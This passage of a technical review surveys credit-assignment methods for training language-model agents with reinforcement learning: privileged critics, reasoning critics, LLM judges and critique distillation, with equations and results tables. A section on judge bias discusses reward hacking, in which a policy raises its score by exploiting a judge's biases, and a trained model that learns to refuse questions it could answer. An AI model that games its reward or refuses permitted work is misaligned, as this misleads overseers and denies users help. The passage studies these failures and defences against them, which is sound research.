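One way to improve the critic's forecasts is to give it privileged information that the policy never has. This is possible because the critic is used only during training. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, trace the technique to robotics, where researchers in 2017 gave the critic the simulator's full state while the policy worked from images.

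In the shop example, the simulated customer follows a script that the agent can't read. Suppose the script determines whether the customer will drop the second exchange. A critic with access to the script would forecast either 0 or 1 after the premature modification, instead of 0.10. The harmless report at turn 4 would then get no credit or blame in either case.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as ArCHer, brought the technique to language model agents. It introduced a multi-turn benchmark called ColBench, in which an agent works with a simulated colleague for up to ten rounds. In the programming half, the agent gets a vague description of a Python function and has to ask about the details. The colleague, a language model that can read the finished function, gives brief answers. The agent succeeds if its code passes ten hidden tests. In the design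 half, the agent writes a web page and the colleague describes how it differs from a reference page. The reward is the similarity of the two pages, from 0 to 1. In both halves, the agent receives the reward only at the end.

SWEET-RL learns offline, from 15,000 recorded programming conversations and 6,000 design ones. In the programming half, its critic is a language model $\pi_\theta$ that reads the conversation $s_t$ and the reference solution $c$. It has no value head. Its score for a message of $L$ tokens is

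$$A_\theta(s_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid s_t, a_{t,<k}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{t,k} \mid s_t, a_{t,<k}, c)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. A message gets a high score if training has made the critic more likely to write it.

The training data are pairs of attempts at the same task, one with a higher reward ($+$) than the other ($-$). The critic minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, a standard loss for learning from comparisons:

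$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A_\theta(s_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A_\theta(s_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss pushes up the total score of the better attempt relative to the worse one.

Comparing totals makes sense because, in a deterministic environment, true advantages add up to the final outcome minus the initial forecast. Two attempts at the same task share that forecast, so it cancels. The printed proof leaves it out, which doesn't affect the comparison for the same reason. The argument is only approximate on ColBench because the simulated colleague isn't deterministic.

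The loss also doesn't show which turn mattered, because any division of credit with the same totals fits a given pair equally well. The critic has to learn the division from patterns across many pairs, with help from what the language model learned in pretraining. The reference solution makes this easier, because the critic can compare a question with the detail it was meant to uncover.

Training the policy takes no further conversations. At each turn, the policy writes 16 candidate messages from the same history and the critic scores them. A random message from the top half becomes the preferred one and a random message from the bottom half the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred message relative to the rejected one. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy:

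| Training | Programming, success rate | Design, win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitation of successful attempts | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on whole attempts, no critic | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |

SWEET-RL brought a small open model level with GPT-4o, which scored 40.4% on programming. Most of the gain depends on the reference solution. Without it, programming success fell to 31.2%, below DPO with no critic. Success was 36.2% when the critic kept the reference but used a conventional regression head instead of log-probabilities. SWEET-RL also needs enough data to beat plain DPO, which it trailed with 3,000 recorded conversations.

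Zhou and colleagues also had several critics each pick the best of $N$ messages at each turn. A value function with a scalar head did worse than SWEET-RL's critic, even though both could read the reference solution. In one case it gave a confusingly worded second-turn message a 97% chance of success. An untrained language model that judged the messages using the reference solution gave only a limited improvement, because length and formatting easily skewed its judgments. Both results favour training the critic on outcomes while keeping the output format of a language model. This evidence comes only from the programming tasks, because the critic for web pages used a regression head.

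Privileged scores can seem unfair to the agent. If the script says that the customer will drop the second exchange, a critic given the script would not penalize the premature modification, although the agent had no way of knowing this would happen. Zhou and colleagues prove that these judgments average out in a policy gradient. But their method uses DPO, which depends on rankings, and rankings need not average out. Suppose that asking a question leads to success 85% of the time whatever the hidden details are, while guessing always succeeds in 60% of tasks and always fails in the rest. Asking is better on average, but a critic given the hidden details ranks the guess first in 60% of tasks. The trained agent asks more questions than before in the conversations Zhou and colleagues show, so the problem may be small in practice. It is still a reason to prefer methods that use the size of the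 advantage.

### Reference solutions and sibling attempts: Le Critique

Venkatraman and colleagues, at Mistral AI, use privileged information in an ordinary token-level value function. The advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V_\phi(h_t, z),$$

where $R$ is the final reward, $h_t$ is the text so far and $z$ is the hidden information. This is the $\lambda = 1$ case, so even a poor critic adds no bias, provided that $z$ is independent of the next token given the text so far.

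A reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the attempt began. The other attempts at the same task and their rewards also meet it. Later events in the same attempt do not. For example, a critic given the final reward would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

This is a limitation compared with written critiques. A critique of the finished shop conversation can use the fact that the second exchange failed, but a value baseline for turn 3 can't. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation, which trains the policy towards the outputs of a better-informed copy of itself, can learn from such feedback directly. They argue, however, that it changes the objective, and that a copy that relies too heavily on the hidden information may teach reasoning that the policy can't reproduce without it.

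They trained a 4B Qwen3 model with three baselines: the average reward of the group, as in GRPO, an ordinary value critic and a privileged one. The table shows how the two critics compared with the group average in training reward:

| Task | Format | Hidden information | Ordinary critic | Privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (assorted puzzles) | Single response | Reference answer | Better | Better |
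| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output) | Single response | Three other attempts and their rewards | Slightly worse | Better |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | Multi-turn | Solved grid | Worse | Better |

The privileged critic also beat the ordinary one on Reasoning Gym with only one attempt per puzzle, so there was no group average. Its explained variance was higher in every setting. Explained variance and reward both improved most on Sudoku, the only multi-turn task of the three. An ordinary critic must solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid, while the privileged critic only has to compare the grid with the solution.

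These are rewards on the training tasks, averaged over two or three runs, not scores on a separate test set. The comparison with critic-free training matched the number of attempts but not the computation, because each critic needed two extra nodes of eight GPUs, which doubled the total on Reasoning Gym. The comparison between the two critics is fairer, since they used the same hardware.

For tasks without useful hidden information, Venkatraman and colleagues propose a mixed baseline called TETHER:

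$$b_t = (1-\rho)\, b_{\text{group}} + \rho\, V_\phi(h_t),$$

where $b_{\text{group}}$ is the average reward of the other attempts. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0. After each batch, a least-squares fit finds the value that would have predicted the rewards best, and a smoothed version of it applies to the next batch. TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried. Against the group average it won on Reasoning Gym and on MiniF2F, a multi-turn task of proving theorems with feedback from a proof checker. It tied on CodeIO and lost on Sudoku.

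Oddly, $\rho$ also rose highest on Sudoku, so the critic eventually predicted rewards well there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that an inaccurate critic early in training harms the policy, which then recovers slowly.

They also found that Li and colleagues' rule of keeping $\lambda$ at exactly 1 for token-level critics is too strict. On Reasoning Gym, $\lambda = 0.999888$ gave clearly higher rewards than 1, with or without privileged information. They chose this value so that the first of 8,192 tokens would receive 40% of the final signal. A search over round values such as 0.95 and 0.99 would not have included it.

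Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, tested a similar critic on maths problems answered in a single response. Their critic reads two attempts at the same problem, one labelled as successful and one as failed. With this critic, a 4B policy averaged 50.3% accuracy over five test sets, against 45.2% with GRPO and 43.5% with ordinary PPO. An 8B policy averaged 51.6%, against 48.3% with GRPO and 47.9% with PPO.

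When the critic got only the final answer, accuracy fell to 45.6% and 48.5%, about level with GRPO. This is consistent with the Sudoku result, because a critic can check each move against a solved grid, but the final answer to a maths problem is little help in judging a half-finished argument. For a coding agent, a reference patch would probably be more useful to the critic than a test's expected output.

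Liang and colleagues also checked the critics against 256 fresh continuations from each partial solution. Near the end of a solution, the privileged critic ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary critic. The results for credit assignment were weaker. Over the analysis and calculation steps that make up most of a solution, changes in the ordinary critic's forecast had almost no correlation with true changes in the chance of success, and the privileged critic's correlation was only about 0.2. A critic can therefore be good at telling which attempts are going well but poor at telling which step made the difference. This does limited harm at $\lambda = 1$, where the intermediate forecasts only reduce noise, but at the lower settings that Turn-PPO uses, changes in the forecast make up most of the credit.

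### A critic that reasons before it gives a number: GenAC

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the critic reason in text instead of giving it a solved grid. In its method, GenAC, the critic is a language model that reads a partial solution, reasons about it and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to give the forecast.

Part of their motivation comes from complexity theory. A transformer with a scalar head computes a value in a fixed number of layers. Some value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time, and under a widely held assumption, no fixed-depth transformer can compute them in one pass unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. Written reasoning adds sequential steps, which removes this limit. But the theoretical result concerns worst cases and assumes that the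 reasoning gets longer as the problem grows, while GenAC's critic stops at 1,024 tokens.

Shan and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They froze an 8B policy and trained scalar critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on maths problems, with ten runs at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied a lot between runs. Critics that reasoned before predicting had lower errors at every size and improved as they grew. VETTA's results on multi-turn tasks are consistent with this, as a scalar critic with two transformer layers led to better policies than one with all 28.

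GenAC's critic goes through three stages of training. It first imitates reasoning traces that GPT-5 wrote about partial solutions. Then, with the policy frozen, it learns by reinforcement from real outcomes. For a forecast $\hat{v}$ and an outcome $r$ of 0 or 1, its reward is

$$1 - (r - \hat{v})^2,$$

or 0 if the output contains no readable score. Finally it trains alongside the policy, which learns by PPO with $\lambda = 1$. The critic gives a new forecast about every 120 tokens.

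Honest forecasts earn the highest average reward. If one attempt in ten succeeds from a certain point, a forecast of 0.1 earns 0.91 on average, while a forecast of 0.6 earns 0.66. No one has to grade the reasoning, because training makes text that leads to accurate forecasts more likely regardless of its content.

The prompt also states the policy's size and recent success rate, because a value depends on which model will finish the solution. GPT-5 is far better at math than the 8B policy, yet its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.129 even with this information. The imitation stage brought GenAC's 8B critic to 0.137, and reinforcement learning then cut the error to 0.051. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage gave 0.056. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from learning from outcomes, so methods that prompt a strong model to judge an agent's progress, without training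 it for that task, may get inaccurate values.

The next table compares the errors of a scalar critic and GenAC's critic on single-response problems. Both trained on DeepScaleR problems, so the other rows test how well they generalise:

| Problems | Scalar critic | GenAC's critic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| MATH-500 (easier maths) | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | 0.052 | 0.025 |
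| GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 |

GenAC's critic has a modest advantage over the scalar critic on familiar problems and a much larger one on unfamiliar problems. This matters in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps changing, so its outputs drift away from those the critic first trained on. When choosing among eight possible next steps, GenAC's critic also picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the scalar critic and 12.5% for chance.

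The policy improved less than the critic did. After 200 training steps, average accuracy on six maths test sets was 51.9% with GenAC, 50.4% with VC-PPO (a version of PPO that pretrains its scalar critic) and 50.2% with GRPO. Two more runs of VC-PPO scored 51.2% and 50.9%. Shan and colleagues report only one run of GenAC, so its lead of about one point over a typical VC-PPO run is at most weak evidence that it trains a better policy. GenAC also took about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as ordinary PPO.

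All of this evidence comes from single-response tasks. In a multi-turn task, the critic would have to read the whole history, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and write a new analysis at every turn. But agent trajectories have natural points for evaluation, and tool results give the critic concrete information to reason about. Shan and colleagues leave tasks beyond mathematics to future work.

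GenAC combines a value function with a written critique. Like any value critic, it forecasts the outcome and can be corrected by the actual result, but it writes out a judgment before giving its score. In one example, the critic gives a correct opening 0.6, then writes that the policy has wrongly dismissed a valid solution and lowers the score to 0.1. Training doesn't check that the written reasons actually produce the score, though accurate reasons presumably help. The policy never receives these reasons, so it still has to find the better step by sampling.

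## Written critiques converted into a reward for each turn

GenAC's critic needed a lot of training before its written reasoning led to good forecasts. A simpler approach uses an off-the-shelf language model instead of training a critic. The model reads a finished attempt, reasons about each turn and gives the turn a label or score, which is then used to update the policy.

The main argument for this approach is that language models already contain a lot of useful knowledge. A model given the shop's rules might identify a premature modification as a mistake in the first attempt, whereas a value critic has to be trained on many failures before its forecast drops after such a modification.

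A written critique might also find useful turns when every attempt in a group fails, which is common early in training and leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled attempts at several agent tasks from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of these attempts, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. The paper counted 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts as giving a useful signal, although an action could qualify just by running without an error.

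A judge can also use later events, which an unbiased value baseline can't. But its scores change what the policy is optimising, so the policy learns any mistake that the judge keeps making.

### A mark for each search

*CriticSearch* trains agents to answer questions that take several searches. For example, to find the date of the mid-air collision behind the film *Aftermath*, the agent must first identify the collision.

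After each attempt, a frozen language model receives the full record and the correct answer. Its prompt defines a search as good if it contributes to the answer or finds something partly useful, and as bad if it repeats an earlier search, misleads the agent or fails because of unclear wording. The model writes an analysis and then a list of scores such as 1, 0, 1, but training uses only the list.

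Let $m_t$ be 1 for a good search and 0 for a bad one. The turn-level advantage is

$$A^{\text{turn}}_t = \frac{m_t}{\sum_u m_u + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The policy update uses a mixture of this and the GRPO advantage for the whole attempt:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \alpha A^{\text{turn}}_t + (1-\alpha) A^{\text{GRPO}}.$$

Of the three values tested for $\alpha$, 0.25 worked best.

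Suppose the same critic labeled every turn of the failed shop attempt and labeled only the modification bad. The other three turns would each get a turn-level advantage of 1/3. With one success and three failures in the group, the GRPO advantage is −0.58, so the final advantage is −0.35 for each good turn and −0.43 for the modification. Training would still discourage all four turns, even though the critic identified the bad one correctly. If every attempt in the group had failed, the good turns would each get +0.08 and the modification would get 0.

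The turn-level advantages add up to about 1 however long the attempt is. With 40 good turns, each would gain 0.006 from its mark, which is negligible next to the GRPO term. The experiments can't show whether this matters, because they allow at most four searches.

The policies were Qwen2.5 base models, and the critics were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Training used HotpotQA, and testing added three other sets of multi-step questions. The baselines included Search-R1, which learns from the final answer alone, and StepSearch, which also rewards individual searches using annotated reference material. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers, using the better version of each baseline:

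| Method | 3B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 23.9% | 35.5% |
| StepSearch | 29.6% | 36.2% |
| CriticSearch without its critic | 31.0% | 35.3% |
| CriticSearch, critic the same size as the policy | 34.3% | 38.4% |
| CriticSearch, 30B critic | 36.5% | 37.7% |

The fairest comparison is with the third row, which uses the same set-up without a critic. Compared with that row, the critic adds about three points at both sizes. Larger critics work better only with the 3B policy, although *CriticSearch* concludes that they work better in general. With the 7B policy, the larger critic improved results on three test sets but did much worse on the fourth, Bamboogle.

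A higher $\alpha$ made the agent learn faster early in training. Training collapsed after about 400 of the planned 800 steps without the critic and stayed stable for longer with it. The reported scores come from the last checkpoint before any collapse, so some of the three-point gain may come from longer training.

### Where to put the judge's scores

CriticSearch rewards each turn with its own score. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) got better results by adding the scores together. Their method, TARL, trains an agent on retail tasks in the style of τ-bench. One task resembles the shop example because the customer wants to exchange two items from the same order.

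The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the whole conversation and the correct tool calls. It gives a turn 1 if the agent acted correctly and 0 for a minor problem or the consequence of an earlier mistake. A major error gets −1, and the judge can give at most one −1 per attempt. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{TARL}} = 10R + \frac{5}{T}\,n_+ - 5\,n_-,$$

where $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $T$ is the number of turns, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the turns scored 1 and −1. (The paper gives the weight on good turns as $1/T$, but its stated maximum of 15 points requires $5/T$.)

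In the shop, the four turns would probably score 1, 1, −1 and 0, for a total of −2.5. With GRPO, this version of TARL then gives every turn the attempt's normalised total, so the turns get equal credit despite their different scores. If the successful attempt scores 15 and the three failures score −2.5 each, normalisation gives +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, the same as without the judge. The judge's scores affect the result only when attempts with the same outcome differ in quality, for instance when all of them fail but some had more good turns.

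Tan, Qu and colleagues also tried placing each score at the end of its turn in PPO. Training became unstable, and rewards fell below those of PPO with no judge. The researchers suspect that this version depends too heavily on the judge's accuracy. Their choice of $\lambda = 1$ may also have contributed, because each turn's credit then includes the rewards of all later turns. Before the baseline is subtracted, the harmless second turn in the shop example would get 1.25 − 5 = −3.75, close to the −5 for the mistake itself.

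On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, an 8B model succeeded 51.3% of the time after GRPO training and 53.9% with TARL, a difference of three tasks. Adding maths problems to the TARL training raised the success rate to 57.4%. The 6-point gain that the paper highlights therefore includes the effect of the maths problems, though these did little for GRPO without the judge.

The size of each reward also matters. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a reward of 0.3 for looking up information that was often too small to offset a negative outcome advantage, so training suppressed lookups that the agent needed. The shop's account lookup has the same problem, since it ends up at −0.35 despite its good mark. The proposed remedy is to check which rewards separate successes from failures and set the others to zero. Per-turn rewards chosen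 without this check lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points.

### Tests written in advance and scores from hindsight

TRCA uses a language model only before training starts, when GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 yes-or-no tests for each benchmark. Ordinary code then runs the tests after every turn. Five evidence tests check for new, relevant information, five execution tests check whether a required operation succeeded, and the other five check for invalid actions, such as commands that the environment rejects.

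Each turn gets two rewards. The first, $r^F_t$, adds a fixed amount for every evidence or execution test the turn passes and subtracts one for every sign of an invalid action. The second counts only new progress:

$$r^B_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1},$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the total value of the different evidence and execution tests passed so far. The combined reward is

$$r_t = 0.2\,r^F_t + 0.8\,r^B_t.$$

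An agent can't increase $r^B$ by passing the same test repeatedly. TRCA adds $r_t$ to the environment's reward and computes a discounted return for each turn. It then compares the returns of turns taken in similar states, as GiGPO does, and adds the usual GRPO advantage.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use neither a written critique nor a separate judge. In their method, HCAPO, the policy sees the successful outcome of an attempt and recalculates how likely it would have been to take each action. An action that seems more likely in hindsight gets more credit:

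$$Q_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{p_t}{\bar{p}},\, 0.8,\, 1.2\right)\gamma^{T-t} R, \qquad A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{Q_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $p_t$ is a score based on the average log-probability of the action's tokens in hindsight, and $\bar{p}$ is its average over the attempt. The group's mean and standard deviation are $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The model only has to score existing text, which takes about 8.3% of training time.

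The method learns little about individual turns from failures. In the failed shop attempt, $R$ is 0, so $Q_t$ is 0 at every turn, including the turn with the premature modification. In a successful attempt, knowing that both exchanges went through should raise the estimated probability of the question about further changes, so the question would get extra credit.

The table shows success rates for both methods. GraphGPO computes credit from how attempts connect through shared states, without using language model judgments.

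| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as reported with HCAPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GRPO, as reported with TRCA | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 93.3% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 94.5% | 78.4% | 83.8% |

HCAPO's gain on WebShop depends on which GRPO results it is compared with. It beats the weaker set by 7.7 points at 7B but trails the stronger set at both model sizes. On ALFWorld, it beats both sets. The paper reports a 7B average of 48.3% on seven search benchmarks, but the individual scores average 47.3%, about level with GiGPO's 47.2%.

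TRCA has the best result in every column and also leads on the search benchmarks, with 48.4% at 7B. However, it beats GraphGPO on ALFWorld by only 0.3 points at 1.5B and 1.2 at 7B, so turn-level credit seems to provide much of its benefit on these tasks without a language model's judgment.

### Throwing away the explanation

A critique of the shop attempt might say that the agent should have asked about other changes before submitting anything. Converting the critique into rewards loses this advice and keeps only the difference between −0.43 and −0.35. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) raises this objection to scalar process rewards in general, arguing that they are too coarse to capture subtle errors in reasoning or tool use. It turns the information in trajectories into written guidance instead.

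The explanation can still make the marks more accurate, because the critic in *CriticSearch* writes its analysis before giving them. The paper also presents the simple good-or-bad mark as a way to reduce the risk of reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without doing the task better. TARL keeps slightly more detail by separating major errors from ones the agent can recover from.

The explanations may also be unreliable. Kumar (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested language model judges on 1,000 summaries and found that changing labels unrelated to a summary's content could affect both the verdict and the reasons given for it. If the stated reasons aren't the real ones, discarding them loses less information about why the judge reached its verdict. But a suggestion that played no part in the verdict can still be useful, because the agent can try it.

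### Plausible turns and effective turns

The second objection is that a judge may reward turns that look sensible over turns that help. In the shop example, the agent got the customer's consent before it submitted the modification, then had to refuse the second exchange. A careless judge could easily approve of turn 3, which was the mistake, and blame turn 4, which was a harmless report. CriticSearch's formula would then give turn 3 −0.35 and turn 4 −0.43.

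*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ is bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Noise tends to average out over many attempts. Bias doesn't, and the policy can raise its score by learning to exploit it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists such biases as sensitivity to the order of answers, a preference for style over substance and a preference for the judge's own outputs. According to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), biases like these lead judges to pass fluent attempts that failed. Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt about a kind of correct answer, the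 trained model can learn to refuse questions that call for such answers, even if it knows them.

One defence is to give the judge the correct answer, as CriticSearch and TARL do. Without the answer, CriticSearch's average with the 7B policy fell from 38.4% to 36.6%; with no critic, it was 35.3%. More than half of the critic's gain therefore depended on the answer, although the full record alone still helped a little.

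Another defence is to let the real outcome dominate the reward. CriticSearch gives the marks a weight of only a quarter. In TARL's scoring scheme, successful attempts get at least 10 points and failed ones at most 5, so the judge can't score a failure above a success. *DRACO* (2026), a method that combines rubrics with credit for individual steps, uses no ground-truth success signal in training, so it lacks this protection.

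TRCA's tests check the environment's feedback, so fluent writing can't affect their results, but they also can't take later events into account. In the shop example, the customer asked for the first exchange and the tool accepted it, so an execution test would probably reward the premature modification. Comparison with successful attempts in which the agent asked first could correct this, but not if every attempt failed in the same way.

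HCAPO takes its hindsight credit from attempts that succeeded, but it can still assign the wrong credit to an action. Tan, Yang and colleagues noticed that necessary preparation, such as walking to a place or opening a container, received low scores. Averaging each turn's $Q$ with the next turn's raised success on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9% with the 7B model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% with the 1.5B model.

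*CriticSearch* also compared its critics' marks with those of 12 human evaluators on 20 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the evaluators about 80% of the time. The 7B critic agreed about as often as Monte Carlo estimates from ten continuations per action, and giving every turn the final outcome agreed least often. These results are encouraging, but people can also mistake a plausible search for a useful one. Only the Monte Carlo estimates tested each action by running new continuations from it, yet they count as wrong whenever they disagree with the human evaluators. Zhang argues that a judge's scores remain a proxy until someone checks them against what happens when the agent continues from the same state or takes a different action there.

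## Training the policy on revised actions and on the critique itself

Other methods use the advice in a critique instead of reducing it to a score. Most show the critique to the policy and train it on its revised actions, and some train it on the text of the critique. The policy has to learn to act well without critiques because it won't receive them after training.

An early method for agents, Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI), did not take that last step. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) had an agent draft five actions at every turn. A second model criticised each draft, and the agent wrote its final action after reading the criticism. The critic was an 8B Llama 3 model trained to imitate critiques that GPT-4 had written with access to an expert's solution.

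An untrained 8B agent averaged 12.7 points out of 100 across WebShop, ScienceWorld and a crafting game, and 61.4 with the trained critic. It averaged 32.3 with GPT-4o as the critic and 23.6 with a numerical scoring model, while its own critiques lowered its average to 10.2. So training the critic mattered at least as much as giving feedback in words. An agent fine-tuned on expert attempts gained much less from the same critic, going from 51.7 to 62.2. Three rounds of practice at using critiques raised the average to 74.2, but the agent still needed the critic's feedback at every turn.

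### Distilling the revision into the first attempt: RLTF

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLTF, a method meant to let the policy do without the critic after training. The policy answers a task $x$ with $y$, a larger language model writes a critique $c$, and the policy writes a revision $y'$. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers mostly taught the policy to revise well and did little to improve its first answers. Song and colleagues therefore added a second objective, which treats $y'$ as if the policy had written it after seeing only $x$.

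In its exact form, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, c)}\left[\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x, y, c)}\,\big(R(y') - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline. The fraction is an importance weight. It corrects for the fact that the revision came from a policy that had read the critique, and with a suitable baseline it makes the update an unbiased estimate of the gradient for first-attempt success.

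The weight is a product over tokens, so small differences per token compound. If each token of a 200-token revision is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004. A few unusual revisions then dominate the update. The weight is also smallest for revisions the policy would rarely have written without the critique, which are the ones it could learn the most from. Training with these weights was unstable even when Song and colleagues clipped them, so they set the weight to 1 and accepted the resulting bias.

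Song and colleagues use the average reward of the first answers as the baseline for the revisions. If a quarter of the first answers succeeded, every successful revision gets an advantage of +0.75. GRPO would instead subtract the average reward of the revisions, which leaves advantages near zero when the critiques are good and nearly all the revisions succeed. With eight revisions that each have a 95% chance of success, all eight succeed 66% of the time, and the policy then learns nothing from them, even if its first answers were mostly wrong. The first-answer baseline clearly beat the GRPO one. It also beat imitating only the correct revisions, which wastes the information in failed ones.

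Their other variant leaves the revision out of the extra objective and trains the policy to predict the critique, by minimising

$$-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

under a prompt that asks for feedback on $y$. It is less clear why this should improve the answers. Part of the explanation is that a policy with success rate $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate even one component of its reward gradient, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique to learn from. Song and colleagues' analysis goes further and shows that critiques can teach the model internal features that rare rewards barely affect, but it assumes a fixed dataset and a much simplified policy.

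The learner was Llama-3.1-8B and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. These are the scores for the first answer, with no critique available:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on answer and revision | RLTF, distilling revisions | RLTF, predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
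| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains over ordinary GRPO are huge on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training ones, but only two to four points on this maths test. The critic is also about 30 times larger than the learner, so some of the gain probably comes from knowledge that GRPO had no access to. But the content of the critiques mattered. Distillation worked much less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct.

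All of these tasks take a single response, so a revision is easy to score. In the shop, a revised message at turn 3 has no reward unless someone restores the environment and continues the conversation from there.

### The same model as a token-by-token teacher: SDPO

Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) needs no revision at all. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, put the feedback $f$ into the policy's prompt and have it re-score the answer it has already written. The model with the feedback is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training minimises

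$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two predictions for the next token are. Only the student's side receives gradients, so the student moves towards the teacher. This is equivalent to a policy gradient in which every possible next token $v$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

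At turn 3 of the shop attempt, suppose the policy starts a modification with probability 0.8 and a question with probability 0.1. With the critique in its prompt, these probabilities become 0.2 and 0.7. The modification gets an advantage of −1.39 and the question gets +1.95, even though the agent never asked it. The critique doesn't change what the model would write at the account lookup, so those tokens get about 0. GRPO would have given −0.58 to every token in the attempt. SDPO can locate a mistake within a message and shift probability from it to a better action, which a single reward can't do.

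Hübotter and colleagues tested how much the finer credit matters by averaging each answer's advantages into one number. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback helped even without the finer credit, but using separate advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position worked better.

SDPO can also learn before any revision succeeds. On the hardest coding questions in the SDPO study, the teacher almost never solved the problem when it wrote a new answer. SDPO, trained on one question at a time, still found a solution in 53.2% of cases within 2,750 attempts, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model. RLTF's distillation would learn nothing on such a question until a first answer or a revision succeeded.

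The best-known result now looks much weaker. SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, but the experiment trained and evaluated on the same problems and held back only some of each problem's tests. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with separate evaluation problems in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* After 200 steps, GRPO had gained 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points on the new problems with three models, while SDPO had lost 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. On the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps with two of the three models.

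Their tests on science questions used separate questions from the start, and there SDPO roughly matched GRPO in the subject it trained on. But SDPO's accuracy in other domains fell by 7 to 17 points on average, depending on the training subject, while GRPO's rose by about one point. SDPO also produced fewer distinct solutions. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites a similar pattern in an 8B model. The model's success rate rose from 71.9% to 73.4% on one try but fell from 83.6% to 78.5% within 16 tries.

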